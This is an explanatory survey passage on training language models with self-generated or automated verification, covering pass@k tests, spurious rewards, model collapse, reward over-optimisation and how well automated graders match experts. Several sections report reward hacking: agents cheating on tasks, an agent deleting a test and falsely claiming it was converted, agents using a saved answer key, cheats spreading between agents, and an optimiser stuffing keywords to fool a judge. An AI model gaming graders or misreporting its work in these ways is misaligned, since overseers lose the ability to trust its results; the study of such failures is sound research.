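The smaller models were poor judges. Qi and colleagues gave them 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The 4-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, accepting 26 right answers and 21 wrong ones. After one round of training on its own verdicts, it accepted 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so the training had made it a better judge as well. Rewriting answers helps only if it corrects more of them than it spoils. In 100 cases, the 4-billion-parameter model turned 27 wrong answers into right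 ones and 12 right answers into wrong ones, while for the smallest model the two numbers were close.

Model size doesn't fully explain the results, though. Qwen2.5-7B is larger than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, but training on its own verdicts raised its score only from 17.3% to 19.4%, while training on true labels raised it to 30.6%.

Gains were also smaller on ordinary reasoning benchmarks. Qi and colleagues trained the same Gemma model on 20,000 examples from a general collection of problems, including proofs and science questions with no answer a program could check. Its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500, which contains competition-style problems, and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on school mathematics. Doubling the number of examples brought little further gain and slightly lowered two scores. Qi and colleagues suspect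 that the model couldn't reliably tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning on open-ended problems. But the training material had also changed, and the experiment can't show which of the two explains the smaller gains.

The sampling test suggests that training sharpened the model's existing ability. Over three rounds on the puzzles, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH-500, pass@32 rose from 93.8% to 94.0%. The original model could already solve more than three-quarters of the puzzles within 32 attempts, so even the models trained on true labels were far from using all of that ability.

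### Training with an answer key

Training with true answers gives much the same result, so unreliable verdicts may not be why pass@32 stayed flat. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with known answers and tested the model on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
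|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when each had 256 attempts per problem. In another comparison, on 30 problems from the AIME, an American math competition for school students, the original model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest of these problems. They found a valid solution to five of the six they could judge.

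They conclude that this training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their results better support the weaker claim that it doesn't widen the range much. They compared models trained with six different algorithms, allowing 256 attempts at each problem. Three of the trained models slightly beat the original model on the same test problems, and all six beat it on MATH-500 by at most 1.2 points.

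Imitating a stronger model worked better. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved more problems than its original version, no matter how many attempts both were given. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning struggles because there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go. Almost any text that differs much from what the model already writes is nonsense and earns no reward, so the model rarely finds a new method. They think better exploration, or agents that act in an environment over many steps, might change this.

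Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Gains*, a study of self-training, that other researchers disagree and argue that prolonged training does extend what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training stalls on problems where every attempt fails, but argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the question as debated.

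### Apparent gains without any training

Both sides rely on counts of problems that a model could solve only after training, and luck affects those counts. Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of 60 recent AIME problems, and it failed every attempt on 25 of them. When they retested the model without training it, it solved seven of the 25, each with one right answer in 128 attempts. Luck can produce this result, because a model that is right once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

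Requiring two right answers would have removed all seven false gains. But when Xu and colleagues compared every pair of their 11 evaluations of the untrained model, it still appeared to gain 5.8% of the unsolved problems under this stricter rule. They therefore replaced the fixed cut-off with a statistical test. They pooled the 11 evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and used Fisher's exact test to see whether the trained model's success rate was significantly higher than the pooled rate, correcting for testing 60 problems at once. To check the method, they treated each untrained evaluation in turn as if it came from a trained model, and they found no gains.

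They then compared four ways of training over three rounds of 256 problems each. In three, the model learned from its own solutions, and in the fourth it imitated solutions that had the right final answer and came from gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI. The last two columns give the number of problems on which the model improved significantly. Ranges cover three runs.

| What the model learned from | Change in accuracy (points) | Of 10 problems never solved before | Of 12 solved 1–5 times in 1,408 |
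|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions that agreed with its majority answer | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0–1 | 0–2 |
| Own solutions, with the majority vote as a reward | +1.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Own solutions that matched the true answer | +1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| The stronger model's solutions | +13.0 to +15.8 | 2–4 | 6–7 |

The stronger model's solutions helped with 8 to 11 of the 22 hardest problems, compared with 0 to 2 for the three forms of self-training. A regression showed that the stronger model's greater overall benefit did not fully explain this difference.

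The third row is particularly relevant to human evaluators because its method uses an answer key, so it isn't a closed loop. Yet it did no better on the hardest problems than the model's own vote. The model seems to have needed solutions it would hardly ever have written, and correct verdicts on its own attempts couldn't supply them. If the same holds for legal work, a lawyer who rewrites a memo to include the cancellation risk may teach a model more than one who gives the memo a low score. One training run in mathematics is weak evidence for this, but the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for DeepSeek-R1.

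Xu and colleagues' result is about problems the model rarely solved, and they don't claim that the teacher gave it entirely new ability. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the teacher's solutions led to gains on five and self-training on two, counting every run, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The researchers also don't claim that self-training can never add ability, since they trained for only about 270 steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

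Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence that self-training does damage. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, they counted as losses those that it solved at least half the time before training and clearly less than half the time afterwards. Training on its own correct solutions led to 106 losses, and training on majority answers led to 88. An untrained model typically had eight. More than half of the losses after training were larger than any change they saw in an untrained model. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the run with 106 losses, so the losses did not show in the overall score. They chose problems on which damage would be easy to see, so the rate on ordinary tasks is probably lower.

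### Gains from random rewards

Even when training raises a model's accuracy, the model may not have learned anything from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on the true answers.

Random rewards should cancel out, because they make each kind of answer more likely as often as less likely. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to "clipping", a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change an output's probability. The limit acts unevenly, and over many updates it favours whatever the model already tended to write, which for this model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

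*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes two rival explanations for gains from random rewards. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly suggests that random rewards lead models to recall memorised answers. The gains also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems. The other explanation is that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models can improve under random rewards for other reasons.

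Memorised tests can't explain all of these gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training OLMo-2, which is not a Qwen model, with random rewards. The prompts contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random text. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training included no real problems or useful scores, so it must have brought out an ability the model already had.

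Some of the reported gains may come from poor measurement of the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the wording and layout of a prompt can substantially change the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models. If a model's starting score is artificially low, training can raise it by teaching the model the expected format, which can be mistaken for an improvement in mathematics.

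This makes the self-play results harder to interpret, because R-Zero and Absolute Zero mostly used Qwen models. Their gains may be real, but a control with random rewards would show how much the self-generated problems and labels contributed.

### Model collapse

Training a model repeatedly on its own output can also make it worse, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's memos mention a rare but serious risk, and the next version learns from 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the risk, and then later versions can't learn about it from one another. Adding new memos by lawyers would restore mentions of the risk. Filtering could keep them from disappearing, but only if the verifier recognises that the unusual memo is better.

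Closed loops can also collapse because the scores become inaccurate. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with majority-vote labels in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Wrong labels do less harm at first, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong majority and so still earns nothing. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. This may be why R-Zero improved for three rounds with so many wrong labels. Wrong labels do more harm once the model settles on the same wrong answer, because that answer then earns the reward.

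A small amount of outside checking prevents much of the damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, getting true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random. In another, checking the majority answer with Lean worked about as well as training on true answers. Techniques that stabilize training without an outside signal only delay the collapse.

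The model's own signals may not show that training is failing. When Xu and colleagues used the majority vote as a reward, all three runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly. In one of them, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the second-last and last updates, while the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

### Small models and short problems

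Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical. Leading commercial systems are larger and train for much longer, and developers rarely restrict them to a closed loop. Qi and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter result suggests that self-judged training may work better in such systems, but one model tested on one kind of puzzle can't establish a trend. None of these experiments tested agents that improve by writing their own skill files.

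OpenAI's disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture shows that a current model can find results no person had found. It doesn't show whether training gave the model that ability or made a very rare success more likely.

That distinction matters less on long tasks. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time will complete the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail the sampling test. If sharpening raised its reliability to 99% per step, it would succeed about 60% of the time. Its users would regard that as a new ability, even though it could already do every step.

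Puzzles also suit self-judgement because the model can check an answer against the puzzle itself, as with sudoku. The sampling test would be harder to run on contract memos, because a lawyer might have to read 256 of them for a single contract to find out whether the original model ever writes a sound one.

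## Whether an automated verifier stays reliable when a model is trained against it

Training teaches a model to produce whatever its verifier scores highly, including outputs that the verifier scores highly by mistake. The verifier therefore has to stay accurate as the model's outputs change, but developers usually test it on ordinary outputs.

Suppose one trademark memo in 1,000 opens with a confident summary that makes an automated grader give it full marks (a score of 1) whatever follows, while every other memo scores 0.5. A developer who tests the grader on 500 memos has a 61% chance of seeing none of this kind. A model that maximises the usual training objective, the expected score minus a KL penalty weighted by β, multiplies each memo's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, the memos with the confident summary go from 0.1% of the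 output to 13%. With β at 0.05, they make up 96%, so the same grader now overrates nearly every memo.

A model can learn to trigger a mistake like this one, which follows a pattern, but not a random one.

### Measured quality and true quality

The best-known measurement of this effect is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. They needed to check the true score many thousands of times, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

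When the language model wrote n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score followed the curve

true gain = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.1, the true score would peak at d = 5, and by d = 10 the answers would be no better than at the start. Reinforcement learning gave a similar hump, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models allowed more real improvement before the peak. A KL penalty did not, and had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

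The exact curves may not apply to today's graders, but the pattern does. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, for example, only the judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes similar failures in systems that review contracts, legal compliance and code. In these systems, a language model acting as an optimiser rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored higher, without any change to a model's parameters. In one case, the judge favoured explanations that contained certain keywords, and the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in the documents.

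Errors in the answer key can do more harm in training than in an ordinary test, where a wrong label would only make the agent lose one mark. In one case, a data-processing bug had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

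The same pattern can appear without training or an optimiser. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model revised its solutions to hard problems for up to 20 rounds, using feedback from an untrained verifier. The verifier's scores kept rising after the solutions' accuracy had levelled off.

### How often current models cheat

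The most visible kind of reward hacking is cheating on a task. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks. The share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

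The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. So small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the best and the worst is far too large to be due to chance.

These rates were measured on finished models, so they can't show how training produced the results. A developer might get a low rate by removing loopholes from the training tasks, penalising their use, or both. The low rates do show that a highly capable model won't inevitably cheat often, but the verifiers used in training may still have been unsound. For example, a model could learn from a biased grader to write long, reassuring memos, without doing anything Gray Swan would count as cheating.

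Low rates of cheating may not hold on harder work either. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the scoring code. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can find an honest solution. Simple changes that closed off the shortcuts cut cheating by 87.7% in relative terms without making the models less successful at the tasks, so developers can prevent much of it once they know what the shortcuts are.

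Agents also overstate their success in real coding sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions and found severe misalignment in about 2%. One agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, and then reported that it had converted the tests.

Cheating can spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's attempt. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection, as 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. If agents improve by reading one another's records or skill files, a verifier may have to keep cheats out of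 that shared material as well as mark them down.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Some verifiers do hold up under training. The best example is a verifier for mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They wanted to train a model to write proofs, but an answer key was little help. Many proofs have no final answer to compare, and a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. Models trained on final answers alone also tended to accept proofs with obvious flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier first:

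1. DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0.
2. The verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and predict the mathematicians' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.
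3. This reward had a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's written criticisms. A second model, the "meta-verifier", learned from those scores to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so invented faults now cost it reward.

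The average mark for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the proof scores as accurately as before. The meta-verifier gave those marks, so the improvement comes partly from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier marks highly.

DeepSeek then trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the main reward. The model also had to assess its own proof. The total reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the meta-verifier gives the written self-assessment full marks, the reward works out as follows:

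| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score for it | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model earns a higher reward for admitting that a proof has failed than for insisting that it is right. DeepSeek added this incentive because, when the model wrote and judged a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors.

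As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler, and mathematicians needed more time to score them. DeepSeek automated much of this work. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times independently, and the meta-verifier checked each reported error several times, with a majority vote deciding whether it was real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof got that score. If no reported error was confirmed, it got 1. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians, then trained a better verifier on the new labels. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human annotation entirely.

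Having the verifier read the same work several times helps because finding an error is partly luck. If one reading catches a particular flaw 20% of the time, ten independent readings have an 89% chance of catching it at least once. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. But if the verifier never notices a certain kind of flaw, more readings won't help.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler rule, which rejects a proof if any reading finds an error. GPT-5-mini judged 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems. With a single reading, it caught about 66% of the flawed proofs. With up to seven checks, each round looking at smaller pieces of the proof, it caught 82%, but it accepted only 85% of the correct proofs instead of 92%. A majority vote over several readings hardly helped, because most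 readings miss a subtle error.

This rule works only if the complaints are usually real. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but human graders had marked correct. Nine proofs had critical errors that the graders had missed, nine had minor errors, and the complaints about the other two were nonsense. Of 20 complaints from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, 18 were nonsense. DeepSeek's second check is therefore most useful with a weaker verifier.

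Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures. The competition results are better evidence, because mathematicians assessed the proofs that the verifier had rated highest. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The verifier had passed the proofs of fully solved problems on all 64 of its readings. On the problems it failed to solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own work.

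If training had taught the model to fool the verifier, the mathematicians should have found bad proofs that passed every reading, but Shao and colleagues report none. The evidence covers a few dozen competition problems, and DeepSeek's own experts did the grading. The system also depended on human judgment, since both the verifier and the meta-verifier learned what counts as an error from expert scores. Still, the result shows that, at least for proofs, experts can define the standard at the start and leave later rounds of scoring to machines.

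### Learning to find flaws from reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan trained a verifier without any expert scores. They observed that when a model can't find the flaw in a solution, it often can after seeing a correct one, because it can then compare the two instead of solving the problem. They had Qwen3-8B write feedback while seeing the reference solution, then trained it to give the same feedback without the reference. They also rewarded it for correctly judging whether each attempt was right.

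The verifier was tested on problems that the original model solved less than 20% of the time. On the mathematics problems, accuracy after 20 rounds of feedback and revision was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. A model four times the size, working without a verifier, reached 17.8%. On science questions that the original model had failed in every trial attempt, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with an untrained one.

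The reference solutions are an outside check. The model can't alter them, and because it can't, by definition, reliably solve these problems, someone or something else had to solve them first. The lawyer-supervised commentary on the trademark licence could serve the same purpose. A model could compare its own memo with the commentary, find that the memo omitted Article 53, and learn to write that criticism unaided.

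Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained verifier to train a better generator. They started with a model that no longer improved with more ordinary reinforcement learning using an answer key. When they trained it to revise its solutions after the verifier's feedback, its first-attempt accuracy on the hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, with no verifier at test time.

The generator's reward depended only on whether its final answer matched the answer key, not on the verifier's scores, so fooling the verifier could not raise the reward. This is a good way to avoid the danger, but it doesn't show that the verifier would have stayed accurate if its scores had been the reward. It also requires an answer key, which most professional work lacks.

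Much of the improvement didn't depend on the reference solutions. This table shows accuracy on the mathematics problems for three versions of the generator, all trained with the answer key:

| Feedback during training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| The model's own | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| The trained verifier's | 31.2% | 43.3% |

So a model can learn a good deal from its own criticism when an answer key decides what gets rewarded. Wu and Raghunathan also tried a version of DeepSeek's second check, using GPT-5.2 instead of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, and found little effect. The evidence for that check therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek's own results. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether their own method works with larger models, code or open-ended tasks.

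### Checks that a model judge can't overrule

Wahi argues that a model judge should advise a self-improving system and that fixed rules should make the final decision. In Wahi's system, a program first checks each proposed change to an agent's instructions and rejects any that edit too much, add too many examples, tell the agent to read files, or break the format of its output. A model judge then reviews the remaining changes, but it can't reverse the program's rejections. Finally, the system reruns the test cases and undoes a change if fewer of them pass.

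The agents work without access to files, so they can't look up the answers. The tests also include a "canary", a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score suggests cheating. Wahi discovered this idea by accident, when a faulty test required agents to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation of the contract. Agents that had found a saved copy of the answer key gave that answer and scored 47 out of 47. Agents given the same instructions but no access to files scored 68.1%.

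Over about 50 rounds, the fixed checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge could assess how a change read, but not how the agent would behave, which only a new test could show. In the largest set of tests, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 cases available to the optimiser and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, which suggests real improvement.

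Wahi acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. It comes from one company's model family and from single runs, mostly on sets of fewer than 20 cases, and other researchers can't reproduce it because the system is private. Fixed rules catch only the problems someone thought to list. When the judge rejects a change, the optimiser can revise it up to three times, so it may be learning what this particular judge accepts. The evidence also lacks a controlled comparison with the same system without the checks.

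When work is open-ended, a program that compares pass rates before and after a change still depends on a model's judgment. In the contract tests, a model judge decides whether each answer passes. The comparison would not reject the keyword preamble, because the preamble raised the pass rate.

Fixed checks aren't always better than model judges. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could easily cheat. A model judge was highly effective at detecting clear-cut cheating, and hidden tests added little. Judges seem to be more useful for spotting tampering than for deciding whether a plausible piece of work is good.

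### Which professional tasks resemble proofs

An automated verifier can have exploitable flaws even when the subject is mathematics. According to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the trick spread to other agents within 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported it.

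DeepSeek benefited because a proof contains the evidence needed to judge it. A proof has to justify every step, so a missing step is a visible error. By contrast, nothing in the trademark memo showed that Article 53 was missing.

A complaint about a proof is also easy to confirm, because the meta-verifier can check the step in question. Some complaints about legal work can be confirmed in a similar way. For example, a verifier can check the complaint "the memo ignores Article 53" by comparing the memo with the article. Raising the complaint is harder, though training on lawyers' past reviews might teach a model to do it. Other complaints, such as "this negotiating position is too aggressive", can't be settled by looking at a text. Asking the model 64 times would mostly show how consistent its answers are.

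One fatal error is enough to reject a proof, so a strict verifier does little harm as long as the errors it flags are real. But advice involves trade-offs. If a verifier rejected every memo that omitted a risk, the model would learn to list every conceivable risk, and the client would have trouble finding the one that matters.

The professional tasks most like proofs are therefore those where a reader can find errors by comparing documents or following the steps. They include checking that a contract uses its defined terms consistently, that the formulas in a financial model match its stated assumptions, that a cited case supports the claim made about it, and that a tax calculation follows the statute. A developer could plausibly train a verifier for these tasks from a limited number of expert judgements, as DeepSeek did. Training one to check memos on settled law would be harder, but might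 be possible if the verifier has the relevant statutes and a good collection of expert reviews. DeepSeek's method is much less useful for choosing a litigation strategy or deciding whether to buy a company, because a second reader can't confirm a mistake from the documents.

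## How closely automated graders match experts on professional work

OpenAI has made the broadest comparison of automated and expert grading. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work, in fields such as law, nursing, finance and software. The tasks would take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

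### What the GDPval figures mean

A verdict counts as 1 if the judge prefers the model's work, 0 if the judge prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between an expert's verdict H and the grader's verdict A is

1 − |H − A|

so identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a clear preference scores 0.5. Patwardhan and colleagues averaged this over all the work samples and used the same formula to compare experts with one another. If there were no ties, tossing a coin would score 50%, so the grader was about 16 points above chance and the experts about 21.

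The experts' disagreement limits what any grader can score, because when two lawyers disagree about a memo, a grader has to contradict one of them. Ignoring ties, the best possible score is between 71% and 82%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across tasks. If experts split about 82 to 18 on every task, two of them would agree 71% of the time, and a grader that always sided with the majority would match 82% of their verdicts. If they were instead unanimous on some tasks and evenly split on the rest, the same grader would match only 71%. OpenAI's grader was therefore between 5 and 16 points below the best possible score.

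Average agreement also depends on which models produced the work. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. GPT-4o beat the human expert in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the human would usually have matched the experts. The grader agreed with experts less often about OpenAI's stronger models, which fits the self-preference described earlier. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

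The models in *GDPval* are now out of date. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Better models haven't made the judging easier, however. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade each of six newer models' answers to 413 questions about European business decisions. When the experts ranked the answers by preference, their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.34, so they put about 67% of pairs in the same order. Rankings based on a checklist for each question agreed slightly more, at 0.43, or about 72% of pairs. Arnal and colleagues conclude that automatic measures fall short of human evaluation on questions like these.

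### Evidence from medicine

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies and found that automated graders' agreement with experts depended on how structured the work was.

| Work | Agreement between graders and experts |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation | 0.82–0.93 |
| Semi-structured assessments | 0.64–0.79 |
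| Complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 |

These ranges combine several measures of agreement, so they are only a rough guide. On complex reasoning, graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. On HealthBench, agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. On MedHELM, another medical benchmark, agreement was 0.47 between a panel of models and clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians.

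That doesn't make the grader as good as a physician. Two physicians may disagree because both views are reasonable, while a grader may disagree with them because it lacks a fact they both know. Agreement can also be misleading if the people checking the grader miss the same errors. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found that 13 of the 49 studies involved no people, and the rest typically involved only three.

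A larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) by Li, Li and colleagues, covers 134 studies. In the 13 that reported how often graders and experts agreed, the median was 83% and the range was 66% to 96%. These figures can depend heavily on how researchers calculate agreement. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. When experts disagree on a yes-or-no question, any answer will match at least one of them.

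Graders had more trouble with clinical summaries. They were poor at detecting repetition, incoherence and invented facts, and their scores sometimes tracked experts' scores less closely than those from BERTScore, an older measure that only compares the similarity of texts. Breaking the work into smaller pieces may help. In a study of hospital-stay summaries, agreement reached 89% when graders checked 13,290 separate statements.

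Good agreement on ordinary cases may not carry over to unusual ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with human annotators was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On altered versions of the concepts, agreement fell to 0.24.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A grader and an expert can also agree that work is bad without agreeing on what is wrong with it. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on whether answers to patients' questions left out important medical information. When a model and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission only 25% of the time. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45% of cases and had nothing in common in 30%.

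In one example, a patient asked about exercise during pregnancy. The clinician faulted the answer for not warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The automated grader instead marked it down for not saying when to stop exercising or which conditions, such as preeclampsia, make exercise unsafe. Either reason justifies a low score, but a model that rewrote its answer using the grader's feedback would still leave out the clinician's warning.

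The graders were also poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. Given one of each, they would have scored the complete answer higher 49% to 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers.

GPT-5 Mini was the strongest of the three graders, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. GPT-5 Mini also decided whether the reasons matched, and for one of the two datasets a model applied the physicians' criteria to decide which answers were complete. The other dataset used clinicians' assessments of 540 answers, and the graders did even worse on it, reaching at most 56%.

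### Agreement compared with catching errors

When most work is sound, a grader can agree with experts nearly all the time and still miss most of the errors. Suppose lawyers have found serious errors in 50 of 1,000 contract memos. Three hypothetical graders check the same memos:

| Grader | Faulty memos caught (of 50) | Sound memos flagged (of 950) | Agreement with lawyers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
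| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 50% |
| Lenient | 10 | 10 | 95.0% | 59% |
| Strict | 40 | 95 | 89.5% | 85% |

The lenient grader agrees with the lawyers no more often than the grader that approves everything. The strict grader agrees with them least often, but it is by far the most useful for catching errors, because a lawyer who reads the 135 memos it flags will find 40 of the 50 faulty ones.

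Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty memos the grader flags and the share of sound memos it approves. It is also a better guide to a grader's value in training, because it is above 50% exactly when J, the measure in Rad and colleagues' analysis of noisy rewards, is above zero.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and compares the company's automated check with a full human review of the agent's conversations. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while the human review confirmed 23 separate defects. Typical defects included adding items the customer hadn't ordered and failing to place an order after the customer had confirmed it.

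But the grader had detected many such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the customer's cart or the confirmation step. Its rubric had categories only for intent, personalisation and "brand voice", so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The poor result therefore reflects how the company used the grader more than what the grader could detect. Adding the missing categories and connecting them to the final check might fix much of the problem, though Zhang and colleagues haven't tested this.

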